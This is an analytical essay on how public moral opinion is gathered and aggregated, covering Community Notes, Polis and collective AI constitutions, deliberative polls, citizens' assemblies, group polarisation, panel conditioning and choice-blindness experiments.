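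*From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) reports research showing that the more polarising the content, the less likely an accurate Community Note is to appear. A reader who sees no note on a post about an election therefore can't infer that the post is accurate.

Truong and colleagues used simulations, in which they knew which notes were truly helpful, to measure how many helpful notes the algorithm misses. When every rater rated every note, the algorithm failed to publish only 1.3% of the helpful ones. When the simulated raters rated as few notes as real ones do, it missed more than 40% in every condition tested, even though all the raters were honest. Much of the loss therefore comes from too few ratings per note, and requiring agreement across groups makes ratings harder to collect.

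In some simulated conditions with strongly one-sided notes, almost 80% of the published notes were unhelpful. This does not necessarily contradict the 97% accuracy of the COVID-19 notes, because a note can be accurate without being helpful, and the simulation depends on its assumptions about how people rate.

### Imitating disagreement

Cross-group agreement is harder to fake than a majority, because a thousand supporters with the same views add little, but it can still be faked. Selvam and colleagues found that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could lift up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the threshold if the core model worked alone. X has since added defences.

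Blocking a note may be easier than promoting one, since blockers only need to prevent agreement. In Truong and colleagues' simulations, 5 to 20% of raters could suppress helpful notes they targeted. When about 12% of raters always marked down helpful notes, even without coordinating, the algorithm broke down completely. It normally ignores people whose ratings are consistently out of line with the consensus, but these raters had shifted the consensus itself. The simulations don't include all of X's defences, so the share of raters needed in practice may be higher.

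People have also tried to coordinate ratings outside simulations. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a note that gained "helpful" status about three hours after someone proposed it. The person whose post it corrected then asked more than 160,000 subscribers to a Telegram channel to rate it unhelpful, and about a day later it lost that status. Journalists couldn't show that the appeal caused the change, since a note can also lose its status through ordinary ratings. They found at least twenty other such appeals by this channel and another.

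Polis has a similar weakness. Its designers prioritized making it easy to join over preventing people from joining twice, and Gelauff notes that one person may count as several participants. A few extra votes matter most in a small group, as the factor of 18 in the first example shows.

### Writing rules for AI systems

In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Polis to help write rules for a language model. Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a list of principles that the models use to judge their own answers. The company had written the existing list itself. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues asked about a thousand American adults, chosen to be representative of the country, what the principles should be (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024).

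Participants proposed more than 1,100 statements and voted on them. The researchers removed hateful, irrelevant and duplicate statements, then used Polis' cross-group score to pick those with wide support from the rest. *C3AI* (2025) reports that the researchers then grouped and rewrote the chosen statements by hand to make a constitution, trained a model on it and tested the result.

About half of the ideas in the public's text also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's text put more emphasis on impartiality and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities, and it more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid. The model trained on it did as well in tests of language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's text, and people found it about as helpful and harmless. It also showed less bias in a test covering nine social categories.

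*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) presents this as a sign that AI companies could involve the public more, but objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The objection is only partly fair, because a statement needed support in both of the groups that Polis found. But people who rejected a winning statement would still have to live with it, and they may not have belonged to either group in any meaningful sense.

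It is also unclear how much the public's choices caused the model's behaviour. *C3AI* notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow any particular principle. The researchers' rewriting, the number of principles or their style may also have affected the model's behaviour.

OpenAI paid ten teams to try out ways of collecting public views. In January 2024 it reported that many teams had seen participants' opinions change often, sometimes from one day to the next. It concluded that a good process has to pick out lasting values but also run often enough to detect real changes. This is sensible but hard to do, because people reversed some of their kidney choices within days for no apparent reason. Some of the changes the teams saw were therefore probably chance, and a new round of votes would include new chance reversals as well as any real change.

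In pilot studies described in *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked more than a thousand people worldwide to review its models' behaviour and propose rules. It compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that says how its models should behave. It found that they largely agreed with the document, and it changed some parts where they didn't.

This exercise tested a text that the company had already written, whereas Anthropic's participants could propose principles themselves. A survey about an existing document can show which rules people dislike, but it is less likely to produce rules that nobody at the company thought of. The company also decided which disagreements would lead to changes.

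### When the groups stay divided

Anthropic's participants disagreed about whether AI should put the common good above individual liberty. Neither side's statements won support in both groups, so none went into the public's constitution. But users still ask the model about vaccine mandates and gun laws, and its answers then depend on the other principles or on the rest of its training, which the company controls.

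When a proposed law fails to win cross-group agreement, the old law stays in place. Suppose there were only two groups: people with no religion, 82% of whom favoured assisted dying in the Nuffield Council's survey, and Muslims, 30% of whom did. A statement in favour of changing the law would score about 0.25 (0.82 × 0.30). A statement in favour of keeping the ban could score at most about 0.13 (0.18 × 0.70), which assumes that everyone who didn't support change supported the ban. Neither statement would have much cross-group support, but the ban would remain because it is the existing law.

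A rule that requires agreement across opposed groups favours whoever benefits from the status quo, because they can block change by withholding their agreement. If abolishing slavery had required support from slaveholders as well as abolitionists, slavery might have lasted much longer. Defenders of bridging can answer that simple majorities also tolerated slavery, and that a minority facing a hostile majority will want a veto. Both points are true, but a veto preserves existing law, so it can protect a minority whose rights are already in law and can also keep people enslaved where slavery is legal.

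Agreement is better evidence of moral truth when people share few sources of error, but the groups Polis finds may share many, because it sorts people only by how they differ on the statements they are shown. Two groups of Americans who disagree about taxes may have grown up with the same prejudice against foreigners, and their agreement on immigration would then be no evidence that they are right.

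### From general statements to particular cases

A vague statement can win agreement from opposed groups. Almost everyone on both sides of the assisted-dying debate would agree that dying people deserve dignity, though the two sides disagree about what dignity requires. If 95% of each group agreed, the statement would score 0.90, but a legislator would learn very little from it. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) raises the related worry that the most widely approved statements may be less relevant to the discussion, and argues that a measure of consensus should also account for how much each issue matters.

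Agreement often changes when the question becomes more specific, as it did when British pollsters described particular kinds of patient. So a high score for a general principle is weak evidence that the groups would agree on how to apply it.

Starting from particular cases may help. *PolicyCraft* (2024) tested a system in which students in two classes wrote policies by discussing concrete cases, and compared it with a simpler system. It measured disagreement by entropy, which is 1 when votes split evenly and 0 when they are unanimous. For a share *p* of votes in favour,

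entropy = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

so a policy with 90% support has an entropy of about 0.47. In both classes, policies written with the case-based system had lower average entropy. Students who used it also reported finding it easier to understand each other's perspectives. This is encouraging, but students in one class have more in common than the opposed groups in a national debate, and a vote on the finished policy doesn't show whether they would agree about a new case.

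### Whoever writes the statements

A statement can win only if someone proposes it. In Gelauff's data, organisers typically wrote 23 statements before voting began. Majorities agreed with 70% of these, compared with 84% of the statements that participants wrote. Organisers seem to have been more willing than participants to raise divisive points, rather than choosing easy statements to produce a consensus.

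The opening statements affect which groups Polis finds, because the software forms groups from people's votes. If the opening statements in a consultation on assisted dying cover only safeguards, Polis will separate cautious people from less cautious ones. It may miss the division between religious and secular participants, and a statement that most religious people reject could then score well in both groups.

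Organisers also decide which new statements to keep. They rejected almost half of the statements participants submitted, and didn't tell participants whether theirs were kept. Rejected statements that had received at least ten votes had drawn about 9 points less agreement than similar statements that were kept. Most of that gap came from people passing rather than disagreeing, which suggests that organisers were mainly removing unclear or irrelevant statements, not unpopular ones. Nobody can check this for statements rejected before anyone voted.

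The software's design also affects the results. Polis is designed to show statements more often when people agree with them. After ten votes each, a statement that everyone supports has 121 times the priority of one that everyone opposes, if the two separate the groups equally well. (A bug turned this prioritisation off between March 2025 and July 2026.) Polis also records authors as agreeing with their own statements. Gelauff estimates from authors' other votes that they would probably have opposed about 18% of the statements he could assess. They may have submitted these to see what others thought.

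Software now writes many of the notes proposed on Community Notes. Miller and colleagues, who work on the system at X's parent company, report that a single AI writer produced 52% of the notes that reached "helpful" status in June 2026. AI writers have helped increase the daily number of helpful notes by 86%. Human raters still decide which notes appear, but that single writer tries to predict which notes will win agreement, and it withholds or deletes those that probably won't. This saves raters' time, but they also see fewer notes that would have divided them.

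## What discussion before the vote changes

People who use Polis vote on one another's statements without discussing them. Other procedures have people talk before they vote, on the theory that a considered answer is a better guide to someone's values than a quick one. The political scientist James Fishkin developed one of the best known of these procedures, the deliberative poll, to find out what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider an issue properly.

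A deliberative poll starts like an ordinary one, with a survey of a random sample. Participants then get a briefing with the arguments for and against each proposal. A committee of people with opposing views checks the briefing for balance beforehand. Participants meet, usually for a long weekend, and split at random into small groups. Moderators trained to hide their own opinions take each group through the arguments, and the groups agree on questions for panels of experts who disagree with each other. At the end, participants privately complete the same questionnaire they answered at the start. Where possible, a control group answers both surveys but takes no part in the discussions.

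Participants in a deliberative poll don't have to reach a joint decision. Members of citizens' assemblies and juries work towards a recommendation, so they have more reason to persuade each other and are under more pressure to go along with the rest.

### America in One Room

In September 2019, 526 registered American voters met in Dallas to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. All but three stayed to the end, and another 844 people served as the control group. Participants rated 47 proposals from 0 to 10. On 26 of these, most Republicans and most Democrats started on opposite sides, with at least 15% of each party at an extreme end of the scale.

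Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, report that the two parties' average positions moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals. On 20, the parties converged significantly when compared with the control group, whose opinions hardly changed. (The 20 include a trade agreement that both parties ended up supporting.) Some of the changes were very large:

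| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the US | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Keep protecting people brought to the US illegally as children | Republicans | 36% | 61% |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |

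The control group matters most for the people who began at the extremes. Someone who rates a proposal 10 can only repeat the rating or lower it, so even without discussion, ordinary wavering would make such people look more moderate the second time. The same applies to the control group, but on all 26 proposals, participants who began at the extremes converged significantly more than control group members who did.

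The organisers of a deliberative poll choose the arguments and the experts as well as the questions, which gives them an opportunity for manipulation that an ordinary pollster lacks. In this case, opinion moved to the left in four of the five subject areas and to the right on the economy, so the event didn't simply push people in one direction. More than 90% of participants also strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group, but they were less able to judge whether the briefing had left out a good argument.

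Discussion also makes a sample less informative for its size. Participants stayed in the same groups of about 13 all weekend, so an eloquent member could sway the rest. If answers within a group had a correlation of 0.05, the 523 participants' answers would provide about as much information as 327 independent ones (523/(1 + 12 × 0.05)). Everyone also read the same briefing, so any error in it would have reached every group.

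### How long the changes last

Ten months later, the participants' policy opinions had moved most of the way back to where they started. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) averaged each person's answers to the 26 polarised questions into one score from most liberal to most conservative. When they compared participants' scores with the control group's, the lasting effect seemed to disappear.

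Just before the 2020 election, however, Biden led Trump in voting intentions by 28 points among participants and by 4 points in the control group. The researchers' estimates explain only a little of this gap. They found that the change in policy opinions during the weekend raised the chance of intending to vote for Biden by about 2 percentage points. They think the weekend also made people more engaged with politics, and participants did follow the campaign more closely, but the measures of engagement had no significant effect on which candidate people planned to vote for.

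Fishkin and colleagues argue that the reversion doesn't matter if the purpose is to consult the public, because the useful answer is the one people give while the arguments are fresh. This is reasonable if the participants went back to their old opinions because they forgot the arguments, but less convincing if they went home and heard good objections that the briefing had missed. In either case, a government that followed the weekend's recommendations would be making laws based on views that the public had never held and the participants no longer held.

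Changes in opinion lasted better in a later online poll on how America runs its elections, which had more than 500 participants. Support for letting people with felony convictions vote after leaving prison rose from 50% to 65%, and was still at 58% three months later, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room*. Opposition to letting party representatives challenge voters at polling places rose from 49% to 72%, then fell to 59%. About half of each change lasted. But three months is much shorter than ten, and the follow-up reports only policy changes that were still significant compared with the control group, so the typical change may have faded more.

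In June 2025, the same organisers brought 175 voters to Philadelphia for a Pennsylvania version. Support for more visas for low-skilled workers doubled from 25% to 50%, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's announcement, *Pennsylvania Voters Bridge Deep Political Divides, Reduce Polarization*. Support rose in both parties, from 41% to 69% among Democrats and from 9% to 30% among Republicans, but the gap between them grew from 32 points to 39.

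The announcement calls the results "an authentic will of the people". It highlights changes among the participants, although the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* summary says that a control group of 502 answered the same questionnaires. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) was more cautious, noting that the discussion took place in a very controlled setting that most voters never experience. The result is better described as an estimate of what Pennsylvanians would think after such a weekend, with a margin of error of about 7 points because only 175 people took part.

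### The Irish assembly and the Irish electorate

Ireland's votes on abortion allow a comparison between a deliberating body and a whole electorate. The constitution used to give the unborn a right to life equal to the mother's, which ruled out abortion in almost every case. The Irish Citizens' Assembly, made up of 99 citizens and a judge as chair, considered the subject over five weekends in 2016 and 2017. Of the members who voted, 87% said the clause should not stay as it was, and 64% said abortion should be lawful for any reason, at least in early pregnancy. In May 2018, 66.4% of voters approved replacing the clause with one that let parliament legislate on abortion.

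The assembly's 64% vote for abortion on request is only roughly comparable to the 66% referendum result, though supporters of citizens' assemblies often point to how close the two figures are. The referendum asked whether to replace the clause, which is closer to the question that 87% of the assembly answered yes to. The 64% is still relevant because voters knew the government planned to allow abortion on request up to twelve weeks. But only about 90 assembly members voted, and even a perfectly random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 10 points.

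The two results could also be similar for several reasons. Irish opinion on abortion had been changing for decades, and both results may reflect that change. Voters may have heard much the same arguments during the campaign as the assembly did, or the assembly's recommendation may have persuaded some of them. In an exit poll for the broadcaster RTÉ, about three quarters of voters said they had always known how they would vote. People misremember their earlier opinions, but this is some evidence against the idea that discussion changed the whole country's view. We also can't tell from the assembly's votes how far discussion changed its members' views, since they voted only at the end.

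An earlier Irish body's votes differed much more from the electorate's. The Constitutional Convention, which included 33 politicians and 66 citizens, backed same-sex marriage by 79% in 2013, and 62% of voters approved it in a referendum two years later. On the same day, 73% of voters rejected another of the Convention's proposals, to lower the minimum age for presidents. So an assembly's vote is not a reliable forecast of a referendum.

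Some politicians and commentators had dismissed the assembly's recommendations on abortion as too liberal for the country, and the referendum showed that these critics were wrong. It can't show that the assembly or the electorate was morally right, since the two probably shared any moral blind spots.

### Groups that look for agreement

When people are trying to agree, discussion may do more than change individual answers. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues tested this at live events in two countries (*Reaching consensus in polarized moral debates*, 2019). In the larger study, 3,288 people rated how acceptable they found several controversial acts, such as a company letting parents choose among genetically varied embryos, and how confident they were. They then formed groups of three, discussed each case and tried to settle on a shared rating. Another 582 people took part in a second study.

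Many groups agreed, including some whose members had started at opposite ends of the scale. The groups that agreed often had members who held extreme views with little confidence, along with someone confident in a moderate view. Navajas and colleagues call these confident moderates "confident grays" and found that they had the most influence on the group's rating. This makes sense, because a person can choose the middle of a scale without being undecided. Someone who has thought hard about embryo selection and decided that it is acceptable for preventing disease but not for choosing height has a position that people at either extreme can move towards.

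However, the researchers did not control which groups had confident moderates, so these people may also have differed in other ways, such as being better listeners. An agreed rating of 5 can also hide disagreement. Three people may accept it because each finds the act partly acceptable, or because two of them compromised to finish the task. We would need to know their reasons to tell whether they would agree on the next case.

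Researchers at Google DeepMind tried using a language model as the mediator. They named their system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who holds that agreement has authority when people reach it through free and equal discussion. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, describes the system and reports experiments with 5,734 people.

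Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a question about British politics or society. The model drafted several statements that the whole group might accept, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. A simulated election used these predicted rankings as votes to pick the winning statement. Members then criticised it, and the system used their criticisms to write a revised version in the same way.

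Members preferred the system's statements to those of a human mediator who had seen the same opinions 56% of the time. They also rated the system's statements clearer and less biased, and their opinions often moved closer together afterwards. The researchers found similar results with a sample chosen to represent the British population. Successful statements tended to follow the majority while acknowledging the dissenters' points.

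The 56% is a modest lead over ordinary participants acting as mediators, and it doesn't show that the system would beat a professional. It is also weak evidence about current language models, since the system used Chinchilla, which DeepMind built in 2022. A more lasting concern is that the participants never spoke to each other. They exchanged arguments only through text written by a program, which did not check whether the participants' claims were true. If thousands of groups used the same model, they would all share any slant in how it summarised a dispute.

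More recent projects have given software a smaller role. The Stanford lab's online platform provides an automated moderator for video discussions, but people still argue with each other directly. Fishkin and colleagues report that the platform has handled up to 1,000 participants in 104 small groups. According to Stanford CDDRL, Meta, Microsoft and several other companies took part in a November 2025 forum on the platform, in which 503 people in the United States and India discussed how companies should develop AI agents.

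### When discussion makes people more extreme

David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie found the opposite of the Dallas result. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), they recruited about sixty people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. People met in groups of about six from their own city to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. They gave their opinions privately, tried to reach a shared verdict as a group, and then gave their opinions privately again.

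The Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. Members of each group also ended up closer to one another, even in their private answers, so views varied less within each city and the gap between the two cities widened. Psychologists call a group's tendency to move further in the direction its members already leaned *group polarisation*.

Sunstein gives two main explanations. If five of six members favour civil unions, most of the arguments anyone hears will be for them, including some that supporters had not thought of. People also compare themselves with the rest of the group. A woman who considered herself a strong supporter may find she is the least enthusiastic person in the room and adjust her position.

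Fishkin and colleagues argue that a deliberative poll counteracts both. Random assignment puts opponents in the same group, and the briefing supplies arguments that nobody present might have offered. Members give their final answers privately and the group takes no vote, so they have less reason to match the others. But Colorado and Dallas differed on nearly all of these features, so comparing them can't show which ones matter.

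A Finnish experiment partly separates the effect of mixing opponents from the effects of information and moderation. In *Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?* (2015), Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä put some people into groups that shared their view of immigration and others into mixed groups. All the groups had a moderator, discussion rules and background information. People who opposed immigration became more tolerant of it even in groups where everyone had started out opposed, the reverse of what happened in Colorado. Good information and a moderator can therefore prevent polarisation even without opponents in the room, at least on this subject.

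If so, the briefing causes much of the change that people usually credit to meeting the other side, and whoever writes it has more power over the result. But Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier deliberative polls in which people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. Both findings can be true if the material affects people only when they discuss it, whether or not they do so with opponents.

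These safeguards are also rare outside organised events. When a church group or a campaign's online forum discusses assisted dying before a referendum, the discussion will usually resemble those in Colorado Springs or Boulder more than the one in Dallas. More public discussion before a moral vote could therefore leave the electorate more divided.

### Disagreeing along one line

Discussion can make a vote more stable even if it doesn't bring people's opinions closer. As the example of the three assisted-dying policies showed, majority preferences can't form a cycle if everyone's preferences are single-peaked along the same line. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean tested whether discussion moves groups toward this condition. They measured the largest share of participants whose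 rankings fit a single line, before and after several deliberative polls.

With three options, a ranking fails to fit a line only if it puts the middle option last. At least one option is ranked last by no more than a third of people, so a line with that option in the middle fits at least two thirds of them, and the measure can never fall below that. The three equal groups whose majorities formed a cycle score exactly two thirds, because the group that preferred the wide law ranked the limited law last. If discussion persuaded slightly more than half of that group to rank the limited law above the ban, the score would rise to just over 83%, and the limited law would beat both of the others without anyone changing their first choice.

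List and colleagues found that preferences came closer to a single line after discussion. The change was greater among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. People did not generally agree more about which option was best, so growing agreement does not explain the change. The effect was also greater on issues that had received less public attention. Abortion and assisted dying have received a great deal, so discussion may have less of this effect on the questions where moral divisions are deepest.

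### Deferring to a process

People who take no part in a discussion still have to decide whether to accept its result. In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn and Eric Landgrebe, supervised by Beth Barnes, asked about 1,000 Americans how far they agreed that each of seven procedures produces good social policy. The procedures included democracy, a debate between well-intentioned experts, and thinking about the issue for a very long time. The researchers then described a future society of extremely intelligent, well-informed and well-meaning people, and asked participants to suppose that a procedure there had led to the opposite of their own view on abortion.

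Agreement fell, but on average people still agreed more than they disagreed with six of the seven procedures, all except relying on what friends and family think. People may be less willing to defer than these answers suggest, because they tend to agree with whatever statement a survey gives them. Most participants also expected each procedure to move closer to their own view, so accepting it may have felt less risky than it would in practice.

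Hobbhahn and Landgrebe ran a second survey to see how much the wording mattered. Responses changed little when they reversed the order of the answer options, or asked how good the result would be instead of how far people agreed. People agreed less with versions designed to make them less favourable, which mentioned that people have flaws, said that the decision-makers had different moral or political views from their own, or specified a result they opposed on abortion.

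Agreement dropped much further when the researchers kept the ideal society but made its decision-makers benevolent AIs. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe still conclude that AI systems should follow procedures for resolving moral disagreement rather than particular moral beliefs, because people agree on procedures more easily. But their own results make that agreement harder to rely on. If people like a procedure less once they learn who runs it and what it decides, they may stop supporting it after the first decision they dislike. A survey can't test this well, because someone who ticks "agree" after imagining that wise people have decided against her on abortion doesn't have to live under their decision.

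## What being asked does to the person asked

The organisers of a deliberative poll expect opinions to change, while an ordinary pollster hopes only to record them. But answering a question may affect people even if nobody gives them an argument or tells them what others think. It might create an opinion they didn't have, or strengthen or change one they did. If it creates opinions, a poll reports views that respondents didn't hold before they were asked. If it strengthens or changes them, people who are polled repeatedly become less representative of the public.

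### Opinions about laws that don't exist

If researchers invent an issue, they can be sure that nobody had an opinion about it before being asked. In *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?*, Jones describes a YouGov poll in which 9% of Britons wanted to repeal this act and 9% didn't, although no such act exists. Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, found that a significant minority of the British public would give opinions on policy issues that did not exist.

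These people may not have formed even a brief opinion. Random answers would also produce an even split, and some of the 18% may have been online respondents who clicked without reading. Others may have guessed from the name what the act did. Someone who thinks the government interferes too much could sincerely want to repeal a "Public Affairs Act", but that answer would be based on a real attitude to government, not on any knowledge of the act. The same can happen with real laws, and may have happened when Ipsos corrected its description of the assisted dying bill and support didn't change.

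YouGov was repeating an experiment from the University of Cincinnati. In *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), George Bishop and colleagues reported that about a third of people gave an opinion on the invented act when the interviewer simply asked for one. Far fewer did when the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion.

Offering a "don't know" option removes many empty answers, but it can also hide real views that are weakly held. Suppose 40% of a country firmly opposes a policy, 30% firmly supports it and 30% leans towards supporting it. If everyone has to choose, 60% support the policy. If all the leaners choose "don't know", 57% of the remaining answers are against it. A pollster predicting a compulsory referendum should prefer the 60% figure. To show how many people have made up their minds, a pollster should publish the sizes of all three groups.

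Most people in Britain have thought about assisted dying, so opinions invented on the spot are probably a bigger problem for newer questions, such as how a self-driving car should weigh pedestrians' ages. The Moral Machine, an online experiment on such choices, had no "don't know" button.

### Interviewing the same people again

A panel survey interviews the same people repeatedly. *Panel conditioning* is any effect of earlier interviews on later answers. In *Attitudes over time*, Sturgis, Allum and Brunton-Smith (2009) proposed that an interview makes people think, and that afterwards they may reflect on the questions, talk to friends or follow the subject in the news. By the next interview they should have clearer opinions and answer more consistently.

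Repeated polling could plausibly make people's opinions firmer and more consistent, but this is hard to confirm by watching one panel over time. People who find the subject boring are more likely to drop out, so those left would look more consistent even if nobody had changed. News coverage can also make opinions firmer between interviews. A better test compares experienced panel members with new recruits who answer the same questions at the same time.

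Binswanger, Schunk and Toepoel (2013), in *Panel Conditioning in Difficult Attitudinal Questions*, compared new recruits with experienced panel members. New recruits said "don't know" significantly more often, but the preferences the two groups expressed did not differ systematically. The researchers concluded that panel conditioning is not a serious problem. This fits the general view, reported in *Panel conditioning and scale reliability*, that repeated interviews have at most a negligible effect on overall percentages.

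The drop in "don't know" answers is harder to interpret than the steady percentages. Experienced members may have thought about the question since they first heard it, as Sturgis and colleagues' theory predicts. They may also have learned that an interview goes more smoothly if they pick an answer.

The stable opinions of the Dallas control group also suggest that ordinary interviews have little effect, as do Kiley and Vaisey's results from the General Social Survey. If the survey's first interview had made opinions much firmer, the second and third answers should have matched more closely than the first and third, but on most questions they didn't. Neither result rules out effects on particular questions, and the two years between the survey's interviews may be long enough for an interview's influence to wear off.

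### Saying the same thing several times

Panel members usually wait months between interviews, but Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992), in *Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Extremity*, asked students for the same opinion several times in one sitting. In their first experiment, 150 students at the University of Colorado answered questions about 15 issues, including abortion rights and capital punishment. Each student saw some issues once in the first questionnaire, some three times, some five times and some not at all. Half of the students answered on a nine-point scale, and the other half circled one of two words, such as "good" or "bad". Everyone then rated the issues on a 29-point scale from "oppose" to "support", and the researchers measured how far each rating was from the middle.

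Students who had circled words gave more extreme ratings on issues they had seen more often, but repetition made no difference among those who had used the nine-point scale. Downing and colleagues think the scale users remembered roughly how strongly they had answered before and stayed near that point. However, this difference between the formats was not statistically significant by the usual standard (*p* = 0.08), so it could be due to chance.

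The forced choice might also explain the result. A student with no view on nuclear power had to circle "good" or "bad", and might then have stuck with that side when a neutral answer became available. To rule this out, the researchers had 61 other students say aloud how they felt about each issue, and told them that having no strong feeling was fine. Their final ratings averaged 9.1 points from the middle, out of a possible 14, for issues they had spoken about five times, and 8.0 for issues they hadn't spoken about. Speaking about an issue once made no difference, so a single poll is unlikely to have this effect.

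The spoken answers also seemed to become more extreme and contain fewer reasons as students repeated them, though both trends were weak (*p* = 0.06 and 0.08). This is plausible, since someone who first says that capital punishment is wrong except perhaps for mass murderers may just say "wrong" the fifth time. If she then takes that short answer as a summary of her view, the exception disappears. Some participants in the kidney studies simplified their decisions in a similar way.

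The effect may have little to do with morality. In a third experiment, students saw Chinese characters in shades between red and blue and named each colour aloud. When they later recalled the colours, they gave more extreme answers for characters they had seen more often. Downing and colleagues suggest that repeating a label ties it more closely to the object. But students had also had more chances to memorise those characters' colours, and someone who is unsure whether a character was pure red may choose a safer answer nearer the middle.

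Repetition might also change how people use the scale without changing what they think. Norris (2011), in *Real or Artifact?*, considers whether people read an ambiguous scale as a measure of their confidence. After saying five times that they oppose nuclear power, they may feel surer of it and mark "strongly oppose", even though they oppose it no more than before. Downing and colleagues expect the effect of repetition to fade.

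If the effect is real, it strengthens the views of both supporters and opponents, which leaves a simple majority unchanged. It matters more when pollsters report how many people feel "strongly", or when a voting rule takes account of strength of feeling. It may also be one cause of group polarisation. Brauer (1995) lists repeated expression as one of the things that can make attitudes more extreme, and people in a discussion state their views many times. Members of the Colorado groups may have become more extreme partly because they repeated their own views.

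### Defending an answer one never gave

People's opinions can also change if they come to believe they gave a different answer. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 moral statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). About half rated general principles, and the rest rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism.

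The questionnaire was designed to change some of the statements after people had answered them. The statements on the first page were partly printed on a slip of paper, lightly glued over another version. When people folded the page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back and came off, exposing the version underneath. The researchers then asked people to turn back to the first page, read three of their answers aloud and explain them. Two of the three statements now had the opposite meaning. A person who had strongly agreed that governments should be *forbidden* to monitor e-mail found that their handwritten answer now showed strong agreement that governments should be *permitted* to.

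People noticed just under half of the reversed answers, even counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had seemed wrong, and 69% of people missed at least one reversal. Most of the missed answers expressed a clear opinion. They were an average of 4.4 points from the reversed position on a scale eight points long, and people missed nearly a third of reversals even when they had chosen 1 or 9. People who thought of themselves as having strong moral opinions were no better at noticing reversals than others.

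Many then argued for the position they had rejected. Three raters read the transcripts without knowing the original answers. For 53% of participants, all three agreed that the person had defended the opposite view at least once. Psychologists call this failure to notice a switched choice *choice blindness*.

### How long the change lasts

Hall and colleagues explained the trick immediately afterwards, so they couldn't see whether anyone's views had changed. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, waited a week before explaining it. They had 140 people in one experiment and 232 in another rate political proposals about schools, health care and the environment on a tablet. These questions were less clearly moral than those in the park. The software then showed each person four of their answers, two of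 which it had moved to the other side of the scale. People could change any answer. Half only had to confirm their answers, and the other half also had to explain them.

People again accepted about half of the altered answers. They rated the same proposals on paper a few minutes later and about a week later, and the table shows how often their new rating was on the opposite side of the midpoint from their original one.

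| | Minutes later, first / second experiment | A week later, first / second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Answer not altered | 11% / 13% | 12% / 17% |
| Altered, and the person corrected it | 10% / 6% | 10% / 8% |
| Altered, and the person accepted it | 73% / 67% | 41% / 47% |

The first row is close to the share of moral dilemmas on which people reversed themselves within a week. The last row overstates the effect, because people who accepted an alteration had been less confident of that answer and might have been more likely to change it anyway. Comparing all the altered answers with all the unaltered ones is fairer, since the software chose at random which to alter. About 26% of altered answers in the first experiment and 27% in the second had switched sides a week later, compared with 12% and 17% of unaltered ones. The alteration therefore accounts for a lasting switch in roughly one answer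 in ten. On the 100-point scale, it moved the average answer by 12 or 13 points at first and by about 5 to 7 after a week.

Strandberg and colleagues emphasise that, among people who accepted an altered answer, the change was about 10 points larger when they had to explain it. This result is less secure than the main one. People who had to explain their answers also corrected more of the alterations, so those who still accepted them may have been unusually easy to sway. Across all the altered answers, explaining added only about 3 points, which could be chance. Among people who accepted an alteration, those who talked for longer didn't change significantly more.

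Evidence from other laboratories is mixed. Taya, Gupta and colleagues tested whether people come to prefer faces they had rejected but were told they had chosen (*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, 2014). According to Strandberg and colleagues, the preference had disappeared a week later. People may have more reason to be consistent in politics than in their taste in faces.

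### Doubts about the trick

Participants may have noticed the switch and been too polite or embarrassed to mention it. Hall and colleagues reply that they put nobody under time pressure, took no side, and made it easy for people to object by saying they had misread the form. Afterwards they asked increasingly direct questions and counted every claim to have noticed. Most people who had missed the switch also seemed surprised when they saw how it worked. These are good precautions, but the interviewer had read each reversed position back to the person ("so you do agree that...?"), and it takes some confidence to contradict someone's summary of your own answers. The ratings a week later are better evidence, because people gave them on paper, among new questions and without anyone reading their earlier answers back.

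People might also have noticed the switch without being aware of it. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* reports unconscious detection of this kind. If so, part of the original opinion survives the switch, which would help explain why the effect shrank by about half within a week.

The experiment also may not prove that participants lacked real opinions. Someone who sees their own mark beside a statement has strong evidence that they agreed with it, and may reasonably look for the reasons they must have had. Most people can think of reasons for and against monitoring e-mail, so being able to argue for the other side doesn't show that they had no view. Hall and colleagues resist that conclusion too, because it would mean that about half of Swedes had no real opinion on the most prominent moral issues in the news. They suggest that the results might reflect an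 openness to change that surveys normally miss.

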